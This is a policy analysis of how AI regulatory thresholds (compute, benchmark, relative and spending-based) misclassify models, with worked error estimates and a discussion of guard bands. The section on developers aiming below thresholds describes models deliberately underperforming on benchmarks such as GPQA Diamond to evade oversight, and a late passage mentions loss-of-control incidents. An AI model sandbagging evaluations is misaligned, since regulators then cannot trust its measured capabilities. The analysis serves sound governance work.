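Suppose there are 10 models for every factor of ten in compute, and a typical error is a factor of two, so σ is 0.3. The rule will misclassify about 1.2 models in each direction, regardless of the total number of models, because those far from the threshold are almost never misclassified.

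If every reading is instead biased by b in the same direction, about f × b too many models end up on one side of the threshold. With the same 10 models per factor of ten, a bias of half a power of ten (a factor of about 3.2) moves five models across the threshold, all in the same direction.

Both results follow from a more general one. If models are spread evenly, the total number of mistakes is f times the average size of an error, ignoring its sign. This holds for any distribution of errors, so a regulator who knows the average error size and the number of models near the threshold doesn't need to assume that errors follow a bell curve.

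### A fixed compute threshold

For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, f is probably between 10 and 30. The GovAI forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts about 15 new models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Epoch's mid-2025 list of existing models gives a higher figure. Of the 25 models with compute estimates, 23 fall in that range, and nine of those lie between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a density of about 30 per factor of ten.

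If f is 15 and the regulator relies on developers' own records, which are typically right to within about 25%, σ is 0.1 and the rule misclassifies 1.2 models in total, half in each direction. If the regulator has to estimate compute from benchmark scores instead, σ is 0.43 and the total is 5.1. The 25% is a guess. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research center, notes that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different kinds of model. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same run.

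These mistakes concern which side of 10^25 a model is on. Legislators chose that threshold because of what models trained with that much compute could do, but the relationship between compute and ability changes over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after one year a fixed threshold is too high by 0.48 on this scale. With f at 15, about seven more models have the ability but are not subject to the duties. That figure is about four at the slowest published rate of efficiency improvement and about eleven at the fastest. Better record-keeping does not reduce it, and it keeps growing until somebody changes the threshold.

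ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a claimed false negative that is much too far below the threshold to be a counting error. Its developers trained it with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With σ at 0.3, an error large enough to close that gap would occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) doesn't dispute the compute figure, but argues that the model belongs in the stricter class because the published work presents it as state of the art in protein design and the AI Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences. Reasonable people could reject this argument for the Commission to use its power to designate. But if it is right, the misclassification comes entirely from using compute as the proxy.

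The number of misclassified models depends at least as much on the purpose of the rule. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many older models. On that view, and assuming compute ranks models correctly, 13 to 23 of the 33 models on Epoch's list were false positives in mid-2025. With the recommended threshold, up to 18 of the top 20 could have been false negatives, because only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 and another eight had no estimate.

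### A benchmark threshold applied today

No law yet has a benchmark threshold, but there is a detailed proposal for one. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the Commission's research center, turns the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" into a number. The researchers tested 33 models on four benchmarks, wrote each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and subtracted 5.25 from the weighted sum of the scores. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5, and 1.98 for the programming benchmark HumanEval.

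For illustration they set the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Seven other models scored within 0.5 of it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the benchmark scores and measured how much the ranking changed. With errors of 5 points, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the old one, which they call a small change. But a regulator needs to know how many models cross the threshold, which a correlation doesn't measure.

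The expected number of misclassified models can be calculated from their table. If the errors on the four benchmarks are independent, an error of 5 points on each produces a σ of 0.26 in the combined score. If the published scores are the true ones and the threshold stays fixed, a model at distance d from the threshold has a probability Φ(−d/σ) of being misclassified. Adding these probabilities for the 32 models other than GPT-4o gives 1.3 expected misclassifications. Errors of 2.5 points give 0.6, and errors of 10 points give 2.5.

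Errors that push all four benchmarks the same way do more damage, because they don't partly cancel out. Suppose contamination added 5 points to each score of every model below the threshold. Their combined scores would rise by 0.51, and five of them would cross, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus. If weak elicitation instead took 5 points from every model above the threshold, two would drop below it. (If GPT-4o's own scores moved by the same amount, the threshold would move too, and nobody would cross.)

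The number of misclassifications depends heavily on where the threshold is. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that by July 2025 a model such as OpenAI's o1 would have been a more realistic reference. If the threshold is at the score of o1-preview, only two other models in the table are within 0.5 of it, and errors of 5 points produce 0.3 expected misclassifications, compared with 1.3 for the previous threshold. But this number is low because the table is old. Few models score near a frontier threshold when a regulator sets it, and more do as other developers catch up.

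The proposal's first step can also produce false negatives, because a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The 65% cutoff is only illustrative, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash shows the problem. Its combined score was well above the threshold, with a 9% chance of falling below it if each benchmark has an error of 5 points. On MMLU-Pro alone it scored 68.4%, and the same error gives it a 25% chance of falling below the cutoff and skipping the remaining tests.

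A longer test helps only if the reading is unbiased. Take a model with a true score of 58% and a threshold of 60%.

| Test | Chance of a reading above 60% with no bias | The same, if contamination adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions | 28% | 81% |
| 2,500 questions | 2% | 99.9% |

With the contaminated test, more questions make the wrong answer nearly certain. The regulator would also have a much narrower confidence interval around it.

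### A benchmark threshold forecast a year ahead

The AI 2025 survey gives a rough idea of errors after one year. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was about 7 points too low on average, and the errors varied around that average by about 10 points. Four results are too few to establish either number, but unlike the 8.2-point figure, both come from real year-ahead forecasts.

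In the earlier example, the threshold is 60% and the forecast is 50%. With a scatter of 10 points and no bias, the chance of a false negative is 16%. If the forecasts are also 7 points too low on average, the expected result is 57% and the chance rises to 38%. Doubling the scatter to 20 points with no bias would raise the chance from 16% to only 31%.

Suppose a regulator has forecasts for ten models due next year, spread evenly between 40% and 80%. With a scatter of 10 points and no bias, it should expect about one false negative and one false positive. With the 7-point bias, it should expect 2.0 false negatives and 0.4 false positives. The total hardly changes, but most of the errors now exempt models that should be subject to the duties.

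More precise tests would reduce the total error only slightly at this stage. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding the 3.5-point sampling error of a 200-question test to a 10-point forecast error raises the total to only 10.6 points.

A regulator may care more about when models will cross the threshold, so that safeguards are ready in time. The conversion is simple:

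error in the date = error in the score ÷ yearly rise in the score

If scores rise by 30 points a year, an error of 8.2 points shifts the predicted date of crossing a threshold by about three months. On SWE-bench Verified, which gained nine points in 2025, the same error would shift the date by eleven months. On FrontierMath, where the best score went from about 41% to 94% in roughly nine months, it would shift the date by six weeks. For compute, if the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, an error of a factor of two shifts the date by five and a half months.

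When progress is fast, forecasts of when models will cross a threshold look more accurate than forecasts of their scores, but the errors don't always have smaller consequences. If a developer releases a model every two months, a three-month error still puts one or two releases on the wrong side of the threshold. Fast progress also doesn't help a forecaster who has misjudged its rate.

### Which input matters most

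We can compare the inputs by varying each one over a plausible range while holding the others fixed. For compute, the starting values are 15 models per factor of ten and a σ of 0.3. Today's reading starts with an error of 5 points per benchmark, and the year-ahead forecast starts with the ten models above and a scatter of 10 points. Bias starts at zero in all three cases.

| Case | Changing the scatter | Changing the number of models nearby | Adding bias |
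|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 to 5.1 mistakes (σ from 0.1 to 0.43) | 2.4 to 7.2 (10 to 30 per factor of ten) | 5 to 11 (one year of efficiency gains, slowest to fastest rate) |
| Benchmark applied today, 32 models | 0.6 to 2.5 (errors of 2.5 to 10 points) | 0.3 to 1.3 (threshold at o1-preview or GPT-4o) | 2 to 5 (5 points down or up, without scatter) |
| Benchmark forecast a year ahead, 10 models | 1.0 to 3.2 (5 to 20 points) | 1.0 to 3.2 (spread over 80 points or over 20) | 2.3 to 4.0 (7 to 20 points too low) |

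Bias matters most in all three cases. It matters much more than the other inputs for compute, but only modestly more for the year-ahead forecast, where a scatter of 20 points causes nearly as much misclassification as a bias of 20 points. The other two inputs, scatter and the number of models near the threshold, can't be ranked against each other because the formula multiplies them, so doubling either one has the same effect.

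The ranges are judgments. Someone who thinks efficiency now barely improves, or who revises the threshold every few months, would estimate a smaller bias in the first row. But the ranking in that row would change only if bias stayed below about 0.29 (a factor of two in compute), the level at which it does as much harm as a σ of 0.43. If efficiency improves threefold a year, bias reaches that level in about seven months.

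### Fat tails

Large forecasting errors happen more often than a bell curve would predict. The crowd's forecast for MATH in 2022 was 38 points too low. If errors really followed a bell curve with a σ of 8.2 points, a forecast would be that far too low less than once in 400,000 times. The crowd didn't use the method that produced the 8.2 figure, so this miss doesn't refute the method, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on the bell curve to estimate the chance of errors that large.

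The effect of fat tails depends on how far the model is from the threshold. One standard fat-tailed curve is Student's t with three degrees of freedom. With σ held at 8.2 points, it gives these results:

| Distance below the threshold | Chance of being above it, bell curve | The same, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | 6% |
| 20 points | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 30 points | 0.01% | 0.4% |

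Close to the threshold, the fat-tailed curve gives fewer mistakes than the bell curve, because its large σ comes from a few huge errors and many small ones. For models spread evenly, the expected total falls by about a fifth, so the counts for many models are still roughly right. But a model 30 points below the threshold is not safe to ignore, since the risk there is about thirty times what it would be under the bell curve.

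Hobbhahn and colleagues' table contains an error of this type. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, third from the bottom of the 33 models and below Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, scored 1.83. The gap is about 17 times the σ that 5-point errors would produce. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe this as a known failure in a demonstration, and anyone who recognized the model's name would have spotted it, but a regulator testing an unfamiliar model from a small company might not.

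### Shared errors

Models' errors produce the same expected number of mistakes whether they are independent or shared, but shared errors make it more likely that a regulator will misclassify many models in the same year. Suppose ten models each have a forecast score of 50%, a threshold of 60% and an 11% chance of scoring above that threshold. The regulator should expect 1.1 false negatives in either case.

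If the errors are independent, there is a 31% chance that none of the ten forecasts is on the wrong side of the threshold, a 9% chance that three or more are, and practically no chance that all ten are. If the errors are perfectly shared, there is an 89% chance that all ten forecasts are on the right side and an 11% chance that all ten are on the wrong side.

Real errors fall between fully independent and fully shared across models, and forecast errors are probably closer to shared. A new training method tends to spread to every developer within months, and one overlooked change in the trend makes all the forecasts too low. An agency whose errors are shared could go several years without misclassifying a model, conclude that its forecasts were good, and then find a whole generation of models above the threshold with no safeguards ready.

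### Developers who aim just below the threshold

The formulas for many models assume that the models are spread evenly, but developers know where the threshold is and could aim for one side of it. Tax authorities face a similar problem. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) cites several empirical studies that found declared amounts bunching around tax and enforcement thresholds, mostly on the side that benefits the taxpayer. Its own model of tax audits predicts similar bunching among firms that can avoid an audit by reporting a certain profit.

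Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, there are 10 models per factor of ten in compute, and developers' own counts have a σ of 0.1. If no developer tries to avoid the threshold, the rule produces an expected 0.4 false negatives and 0.4 false positives. Three of the models would have used between one and two times the threshold. If their developers cut back until their own count is 9 × 10^25, each of these models still has about a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold because of error in the count. The expected number of false negatives rises to 1.4, and false positives nearly disappear because hardly any models are left just above the threshold.

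That calculation assumes the developers are honest about their counts. Even with perfect counts, three models that would have faced the duties no longer do, though they are nearly as capable as planned. They are correctly classified under the letter of the law, but whether to call them false negatives depends on the law's purpose. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute creates an incentive to design models that technically comply while avoiding its purpose.

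Benchmark thresholds encourage the same behavior and make it easier. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a developer who wanted a lower combined score to underperform on the benchmark that reduced it most. Under their weights, that is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was 0.115 above the threshold, so losing 3.6 points on that benchmark alone would have been enough to bring it under. They think companies' reputations provide some protection, because customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. They also suggest using the regulator's result instead of the developer's if the regulator gets a much higher score with the same methods.

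There is no good evidence yet that AI developers bunch their models just below thresholds. Epoch's list has nine models between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it dates from mid-2025, before the EU's duties for such models applied, so their developers had little reason to stay below 10^25. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are under 10^26 FLOP, but probably not to avoid a threshold there, since the company has been asking for a lower one. Once a few dozen developers have reported their compute, an agency could look for bunching by comparing the number of models just below its threshold with the number just above.

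## Which ways of drawing the line survive a wrong forecast?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient. Some other designs tolerate this, but each is vulnerable to some other error.

### Thresholds that move with the largest training run

Kumar and Manning examine a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. A regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and set the threshold for the next three, so developers would always know the exact threshold.

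| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

These are median forecasts. (The figures for the fixed thresholds are differences between cumulative medians, so they are approximate.)

The last column is steady largely because Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. If total compute grows twice as fast as expected, the largest run and the threshold grow with it, and the count hardly changes. The count depends instead on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If that share is half, little compute is left for other runs of similar size, but if it is a twentieth, there is room for many.

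Nobody knows that share in advance, so the 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models, which is proportionally wider than the interval of 45 to 148 for the total above 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold makes a regulator's workload steadier over time without making any one year easier to predict. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54, while the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run was steadier, at 7, 19, 16 and 11.

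A relative compute threshold doesn't solve the efficiency problem and can make it worse. If the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos is right, the threshold would now be at least 1.3 × 10^26. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

The regulator also has to know how large the largest run was. Outside estimates can vary sixfold depending on the chip speed and utilization they assume, and the threshold would vary by the same factor. A company could also game the rule, though it would be expensive, by training one enormous model to raise the threshold for all its smaller ones.

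### Does an old danger go away?

The main objection to relative thresholds is that a dangerous model doesn't become safer because somebody trains a bigger one. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26 and the rule covers the model. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold passes 2 × 10^26 after five and a half months, and the developer no longer has any duties under the rule, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

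At that growth rate, even today's largest model falls below the relative threshold after about 18 months. New models with the same ability can fall below it sooner, because the compute needed to train them drops while the threshold rises. If that compute drops threefold a year, a developer could match the ability of today's largest model and stay below the relative threshold after ten and a half months. If the threshold were fixed at a tenth of the compute used for today's largest run, this would take about 25 months.

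Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Position matters for some dangers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible developers at the frontier can give society time to prepare defenses before an ability spreads. This is plausible for hacking, because by the time a small company's model can find a browser flaw, a stronger model may already have found it and the vendor may have fixed it. It is less plausible for biology, because defenses such as vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

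Covering every model that exceeds either a relative threshold or a fixed one would not provide both benefits for long. As training runs grow, the fixed threshold would soon be the lower of the two, and the number of covered models would start rising again. If more and more models have a dangerous ability, no rule can cover all of them and also keep the number of covered models constant.

### Defining the frontier by performance

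*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". This definition doesn't depend on compute, so it still works if forecasts of compute growth or efficiency are wrong. A distilled model counts as frontier if it performs well enough. Contamination that inflates every model's score equally mostly cancels out, because the definition compares models with each other.

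The hard part of applying this rule is measuring how far a model is behind the frontier. On the hypothetical benchmark used earlier, a year of frontier progress adds 1.1 to the log-odds of a score. The typical scatter of a single score around a model's general ability was 0.449, or about five months of progress. A model that appears to be six months behind could therefore be level with the frontier or fifteen months behind. Averaging scores across many benchmarks narrows this range. Saturated benchmarks make the measurement useless because models bunched near the maximum score all look level with the frontier, so the rule covers too many of them.

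A year's lag also means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate. If that held across the industry, the definition would cover models about twice as far behind in ability as its drafters might have intended.

Regulators would also have to decide whether unreleased models count toward the frontier. If a company has an internal model eight months ahead of anything public, a model five months behind the public frontier is thirteen months behind the actual one. Whether the rule covers the trailing model depends on which frontier regulators use.

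A developer could game a performance definition by making its model underperform on the tests. The definition also can't trigger duties before there is a model to test, and it stops covering old dangers, just as a relative compute threshold does.

### The EU's two corrections

The EU's rebuttal procedure can correct false positives, and the Commission can correct false negatives by designating models below 10^25 FLOP. Rebuttal is likely to work better than designation because a developer whose model is wrongly above the threshold knows about the problem and has good reason to report it, but has no reason to report a model that is wrongly below. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. They also point to the criterion of 10,000 registered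 business users, although a model reaches that number only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

Designation could also be a lot of work. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the Commission would have to find and designate about seven models every year to keep up.

A developer could game a rebuttal by submitting weak test results, so the Commission needs results that the developer didn't produce alone. Letting companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them would be worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy to warn that many companies may then do nothing.

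### Adding money to the test

The American state laws add a financial condition for their heavier duties. While SB 53 was before the legislature, lawmakers added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis. They later raised it to $500 million, one of several changes made in response to opponents' concerns, according to a second Assembly analysis.

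A revenue condition limits the damage if forecasters underestimate how many models will exceed the compute threshold. Even if ten times as many do as expected, the heavier duties fall only on companies with large revenues. But when a law requires both conditions, the revenue condition can only remove models from its scope. It can't bring in models that the compute threshold wrongly misses, and it wrongly excludes others, such as a very capable model from a laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

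Training cost is a worse condition than revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, according to the California Assembly. If computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as Epoch assumes, the compute that $100 million buys doubles in just over two and a half years. The cost condition therefore works like a compute threshold that slowly rises, when the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

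A company's total spending on AI research is a better measure. It covers a laboratory without revenue and leaves out a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Efficiency gains also affect it less, because a company that needs less compute for each model will often spend the savings on more research. Companies could try to hide spending in their accounts, so the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts AI spending whether a company treats it as an expense or as an investment.

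All these conditions encourage companies to stay just under the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concerns that companies will stay just below SB 53's compute threshold or structure their operations to avoid its revenue threshold.

### Covering the developer

A law could also drop the compute condition and cover all models from any company above a certain size. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a related case for auditing whole companies. It argues that risk also depends on a company's security and decision-making, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

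A threshold based on a company's AI research spending is attractive when forecasts are poor, because the largest developers are far above any plausible threshold. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research exceeds a $100 million threshold by a factor of 50, so a twofold error would not change whether it is covered. The same company's models may be much closer to a compute threshold, and may fall on both sides of it.

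Bommasani and colleagues advise against most thresholds based on the developer. They note that small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and that even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small if a regulator counts employees. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids covering those companies, but it still misses a small company with a dangerous model. A large company could also try to stay under the threshold by moving its research into a separate firm, so the law would have to add up the spending of related companies.

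### Who can change the number?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. In the EU, the Commission can update the threshold by delegated act, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's yearly review can only recommend changes. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents that review as a response to "scope creep", a worry about false positives.

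California has considered stronger powers. SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power in the same round of changes that raised the revenue threshold.

Delays in resetting the threshold can matter as much as how often it is reset. Suppose again that there are 15 models per factor of ten and that efficiency improves threefold a year. A regulator that resets the threshold once a year would miss 3.6 capable models on average. If each reset takes another year to get through a legislature, the average rises to 10.7.

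Legislators could reduce the delay by writing a schedule into the law. If the threshold automatically fell threefold a year, after one year it would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.8 across the published range of efficiency estimates and would misclassify three or four models, while a fixed threshold would miss four to eleven. The schedule's errors would still build up, so somebody would have to check it every year or two.

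The power to update a threshold helps only if regulators use it, and the Commission has left 10^25 FLOP unchanged. Changing the number may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric altogether, which would help if training compute stopped being a useful guide to ability. But flexibility leaves developers less certain about which rules will apply to a model they are planning, and every revision gives them another chance to lobby.

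### Four models compared

Four invented models make the differences easier to see. Suppose the largest training run so far is 10^27 FLOP.

- The giant model used all of that, and its developer spends billions a year on AI.
- The efficient model is just as capable but took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer is just as large.
- The ordinary model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It comes from a start-up that spends $30 million a year, and it is two years behind the frontier.
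- The specialist model took 10^24 FLOP. It comes from a small company and is dangerous in biology but weak at everything else.

Suppose also that every model except the ordinary one deserves the heavier duties.

| Design | Giant | Efficient | Ordinary | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | No | No |
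| Within a year of the best performance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| Above 10^25 FLOP and $100 million in AI spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any model from a company with $100 million in AI spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests for particular dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if somebody tests it |

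Five of the seven designs miss the specialist model. The other two catch it only if an official or evaluator thinks to look at a small company's model.

The two spending rules look good in the table because the ordinary model's developer spends little. If a company that spent $150 million a year had developed the same model, both rules would produce a false positive, but the performance definition would still exclude it.

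### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The Commission's outside experts favor 10^26 FLOP, mainly to avoid covering too many older models, while Anthropic favors 10^25 for large developers, mainly so that efficient new models aren't missed.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But he objected to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

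Sacks returned to the subject in November, and he clearly fears false positives more than false negatives. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established companies from competition. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

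The concern about start-ups has some basis. Under the assumptions behind the Mythos estimate and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, so the lower threshold would cover about twice as many models.

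The hundredfold gap is less convincing. Anthropic's disclosure in December implies that some frontier models took less than ten times the proposed threshold. A condition on the developer's size would also spare most start-ups the heavier duties, at least at first. Sacks's "eventually" is fair, though, because a dollar amount fixed in law covers more companies as the industry grows.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A threshold that catches every dangerous model doesn't achieve much if the government can't then act against those models.

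Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that California's AB 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, also moves the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company. A smaller developer above 10^25 FLOP would still have some duties, but fewer.

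AB 1's sponsors seem to fear false negatives more than false positives, but they also try to limit the burden a false positive places on a small company. Mowshowitz supports the bill and rejects the charge that such rules favor the leading laboratories, arguing that the meaningful restrictions apply only to those laboratories.

The bill would also extend incident reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those in the summer of 2026. SB 53 may have failed to cover the Hugging Face incident because of its compute threshold or its narrow definition of a reportable incident, and AB 1 would change both.

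However, lowering the threshold tenfold helps for only about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If the law took effect a year after that, about half of the two years would already have passed.

The Center for Data Innovation warns against both over-inclusion, which it calls a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and under-inclusion, which leaves risky systems unregulated. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult the private sector, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly.

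This is the only proposal in the dispute that could cover the specialist model by definition. It would also have all the problems of test scores, including contamination and weak elicitation, and developers would help write the definition that decides whether the law covers them. Since the agency can't test every model, it would probably still need an easy way to choose which ones to test, and compute is the obvious candidate.

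How low the threshold should be depends partly on what each error costs. Suppose the 84 extra models above 10^25 FLOP each cost their developers $1 million a year in compliance, or $84 million in total. If the only benefit were preventing a catastrophe that does $1 billion of damage, the lower threshold would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 8.4 percentage points to break even. For a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, it would only have to cut the chance by 0.084 percentage points. So people who agree on every forecast can still reasonably prefer different thresholds: 10^26 if they expect AI disasters to be rare and fairly small, or 10^25 if they take the possibility of a very large one seriously.

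## What should a rule do when a model is close to the line?

Inspectors in factories and laboratories often have to decide what to do about a reading close to a legal limit, and there is an international guide on the subject, JCGM 106. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces it in full. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which harmonizes the rules for measuring instruments.)

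The guide distinguishes between two limits. The tolerance limit applies to an item's true value, which nobody can observe directly, and the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. If the two limits are the same, an inspector whose reading falls almost exactly on the limit has about a 50% chance of making the wrong decision.

An inspector can instead move the acceptance limit away from the tolerance limit. The gap between them is called a guard band, and it makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. With AI thresholds, most of the harm from a false negative falls on the public, while a false positive harms the developer.

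Whether to raise or lower the limit depends on which mistake is worse. In one of the guide's examples, police use a radar with a 2% error on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more.

A manufacturer of precision resistors has the opposite concern, because it doesn't want to ship bad ones. Of every 100 resistors it makes, 90 meet the specification. With a narrow guard band inside the specification, the inspection accepts 83 good resistors and one bad one. It rejects the other 16, seven of which meet the specification.

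A law could require safeguards once a model's estimated capability is somewhat below the threshold, so that an error in the estimate is less likely to leave a model that is actually above it without them. The law could fine a developer for lacking safeguards only if the estimate is well above the threshold, so that an error is less likely to penalize a developer whose model is actually below it.

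### How wide should the margin be?

In an AI rule, the guard band is a safety margin below the threshold within which the rule already applies. Its ideal width depends on how much worse a false negative is than a false positive.

Suppose a false positive does 1 unit of harm, a false negative does k units, and p is the chance that a model with a given reading belongs above the threshold. The expected harm is k × p if the regulator does nothing and 1 − p if it imposes the duties, so imposing them is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, the regulator should impose the duties whenever p is above 10%.

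If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and T is the threshold, that condition becomes:

act when the reading exceeds T − σΦ⁻¹(k/(1 + k))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The margin for k = 9 is therefore 1.28σ. With a threshold of 60% and a σ of 8.2 points, the margin is 10.5 points and the rule applies from 49.5%.

The price is the number of extra models that the rule covers. This table assumes one model for every four points of score:

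| Cost of a false negative (k) | Act if the chance of being above 60% exceeds | Rule acts from | Expected false negatives | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 25% | 54.5% | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 49.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 1% | 40.9% | 0.01 | 4.8 |

With k = 9, the rule covers an average of 2.6 more models than it would without a margin, of which 0.7 belong above the threshold and 1.9 don't. The margin is worthwhile if a false negative really is nine times as bad as a false positive. Widening it further, from k = 9 to k = 99, adds about 23 harmless models for each additional dangerous one.

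### Nobody agrees on k

The earlier figures were $1 million a year in compliance costs and $100 billion in damage from a catastrophe. If missing a dangerous model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year, the expected damage is $10 million a year, so k is 10. If the catastrophe would do only $1 billion of damage, k is 0.1. The formula then gives a limit of about 71%, and the regulator waits for clear evidence, as the traffic police do.

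Legislators who leave out the margin are still choosing a value for k, because a rule that takes effect at exactly 60% implies that k is 1. They are treating a missed dangerous model as no worse than an unnecessary compliance bill, which few people would defend for biological weapons.

The disagreement also has a fairly small effect on when to act. Raising k from 9 to 99 widens the margin only from 10.5 to 19.1 points, so two people who disagree elevenfold about the stakes would set margins less than nine points apart.

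Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to do this, because it involves weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the decision to developers. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers must define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't start accepting more risk just before a release.

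### The margin depends on knowing σ

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, included a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

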